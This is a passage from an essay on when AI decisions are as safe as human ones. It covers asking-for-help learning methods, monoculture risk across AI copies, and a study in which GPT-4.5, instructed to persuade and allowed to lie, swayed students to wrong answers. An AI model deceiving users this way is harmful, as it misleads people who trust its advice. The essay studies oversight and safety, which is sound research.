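It is easy to tell the AI to treat a missing verdict as the worst possible rating. People have also written a great deal about disasters that haven't happened, and almost all oppose human extinction. Christiano's overseer doesn't have to survive the event either, because the session in which he rates it is imagined. So a model can predict that people would condemn an action even if it would leave nobody alive to judge it. Learning which actions carry that risk is much harder, because the results of the worst ones will never appear in the training data.

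*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem without relying on verdicts. Most learning methods try everything to see what works, and their guarantees usually allow the total number of mistakes to keep growing as long as the average per decision falls. If a system makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million, its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but it still isn't safe if a single mistake can be fatal.

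They therefore multiply the chances of surviving each step instead of adding up rewards. A system that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The system never learns how safe a step was, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its only source of information is a mentor who can show it what to do.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, any system either keeps asking the mentor too often or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But their second result is that, under two assumptions, there is a method that asks less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero. The first assumption is that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations. The second is that the mentor's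 way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to worlds where an action can permanently change what is possible later. In those worlds, both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

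This answers the problem of missing verdicts, but it requires the AI to ask a mentor before acting and the mentor to know which action is safe. Nobody could have shown the AI at the chemical plant how to adjust 3,000 valves a second, and the most similar situation that an operator understands may still be too different.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 water companies each have to decide whether a new treatment chemical is safe. If they decide independently and each has a 1% chance of error, about ten will get it wrong. If they all use copies of one AI that also has a 1% chance of error, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no company gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do.

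| | 1,000 independent deciders | 1,000 copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least 30 errors | Less than one in a million | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 err | One in 10^2,000 | 1% |

If the country can supply bottled water to ten districts but not to 1,000, the copies are far more dangerous than the companies, even though each copy is as reliable as the company it advises. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% reduces the expected number of errors to one, but still leaves a 0.1% chance that all the companies fail together.

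Economists and computer scientists call this *monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to every organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judgements would. Peng and Garg found in 2024 that monoculture can also help applicants find suitable matches, though it makes results less predictable for some of them.

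Language models come fairly close to the extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.679. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this formula, ten copies with ρ = 0.679 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even 1,000 copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, so adding nine more brought no benefit.

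People aren't independent either. Engineers at different water companies read the same journals and follow the same regulations, so the first column of the table makes them look more independent than they are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that measuring excess agreement depends on how much agreement you expect from independent systems, and on which systems and questions you include. Two models that both answer easy questions correctly will agree often, even if they share no flaws. A fair test would compare the copies with real engineers facing the same decisions, which the forecasting experiment didn't do.

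Still, 1,000 engineers are unlikely to be as similar as 1,000 copies. Following predicted verdicts would bring back some variety if each copy predicted a different judge, because the companies' managers have different views. But it would not help if all the copies were wrong about the same fact, such as what the chemical does to lead pipes.

### People who take AI advice are not unaided

For many decisions, the real alternative to letting an AI decide is a person deciding with an AI's advice. An operator who won't let an AI run a plant may still ask one what an alarm means. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users.

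Jones and colleagues tested how well people notice that such advice is bad. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

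| Last question | Feedback | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. In that last experiment, the students began with the correct answer and an average confidence of 95%, yet the unreliable assistant persuaded nearly half of them to change it. Their trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw that the assistant was wrong.

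The results show that people can be poor at detecting bad advice. They don't show how often ordinary advice misleads people, because the assistant, GPT-4.5, had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to lie. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, hard to interpret or missing.

This affects the safety claim in two ways. The forum post's test may be too strict. If operators have a 2% chance of an accident alone and a 3% chance with AI advice, an AI with a 2.5% chance fails the test, even though it is safer than the advised operators who would otherwise make the decisions. The test may also be too lenient. If good advice reduces the operators' risk to 1%, an AI with a risk of 1.5% passes, but the plant would be safer if the operators kept making the decisions and used the advice.

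The experiment also gives some support for judging in hindsight. Students who learned the right answers became more sceptical of the unreliable assistant, and a judge who sees outcomes gets similar feedback. A supervisor who approves an AI's actions without ever learning how they turned out is like the students who didn't learn the right answers, and probably adds little protection.

### When the claim holds

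The valve contract meets nearly all the conditions for the claim. The AI picks from suppliers the purchasing manager could have picked herself, so it is unlikely to cause a kind of harm she could not have caused. A bad supplier costs money, but the firm survives and can change suppliers. She sees the delivery records, and the AI can ask her before it signs anything. If she rates decisions with their risks in mind, and the supplier can't influence her with flattering reports, following her predicted verdict is probably at least as safe as leaving her to decide alone.

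Each of these conditions can fail separately. If a firm lets the AI sign 10,000 contracts a day, more contracts can go wrong, even if each is as safe as hers. If every firm in the industry uses the same system, one error about a valve could stop them all. And if the AI starts designing its own valves, her past behaviour is no longer evidence of how safe the results will be.

A firm can also test the claim for ordinary harms by running a trial in which it randomly assigns contracts to the manager alone, the manager with AI advice, or the AI alone, and compares the losses. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one decision in 100, it needs about 300 decisions in a row without one. For a harm that people cause once in a million decisions, it would need about three million harmless decisions in a row. The chemical plant can't run that trial, so it would have to restrict the AI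 to actions its operators already understand and have the AI ask them whenever it is unsure what they would do.
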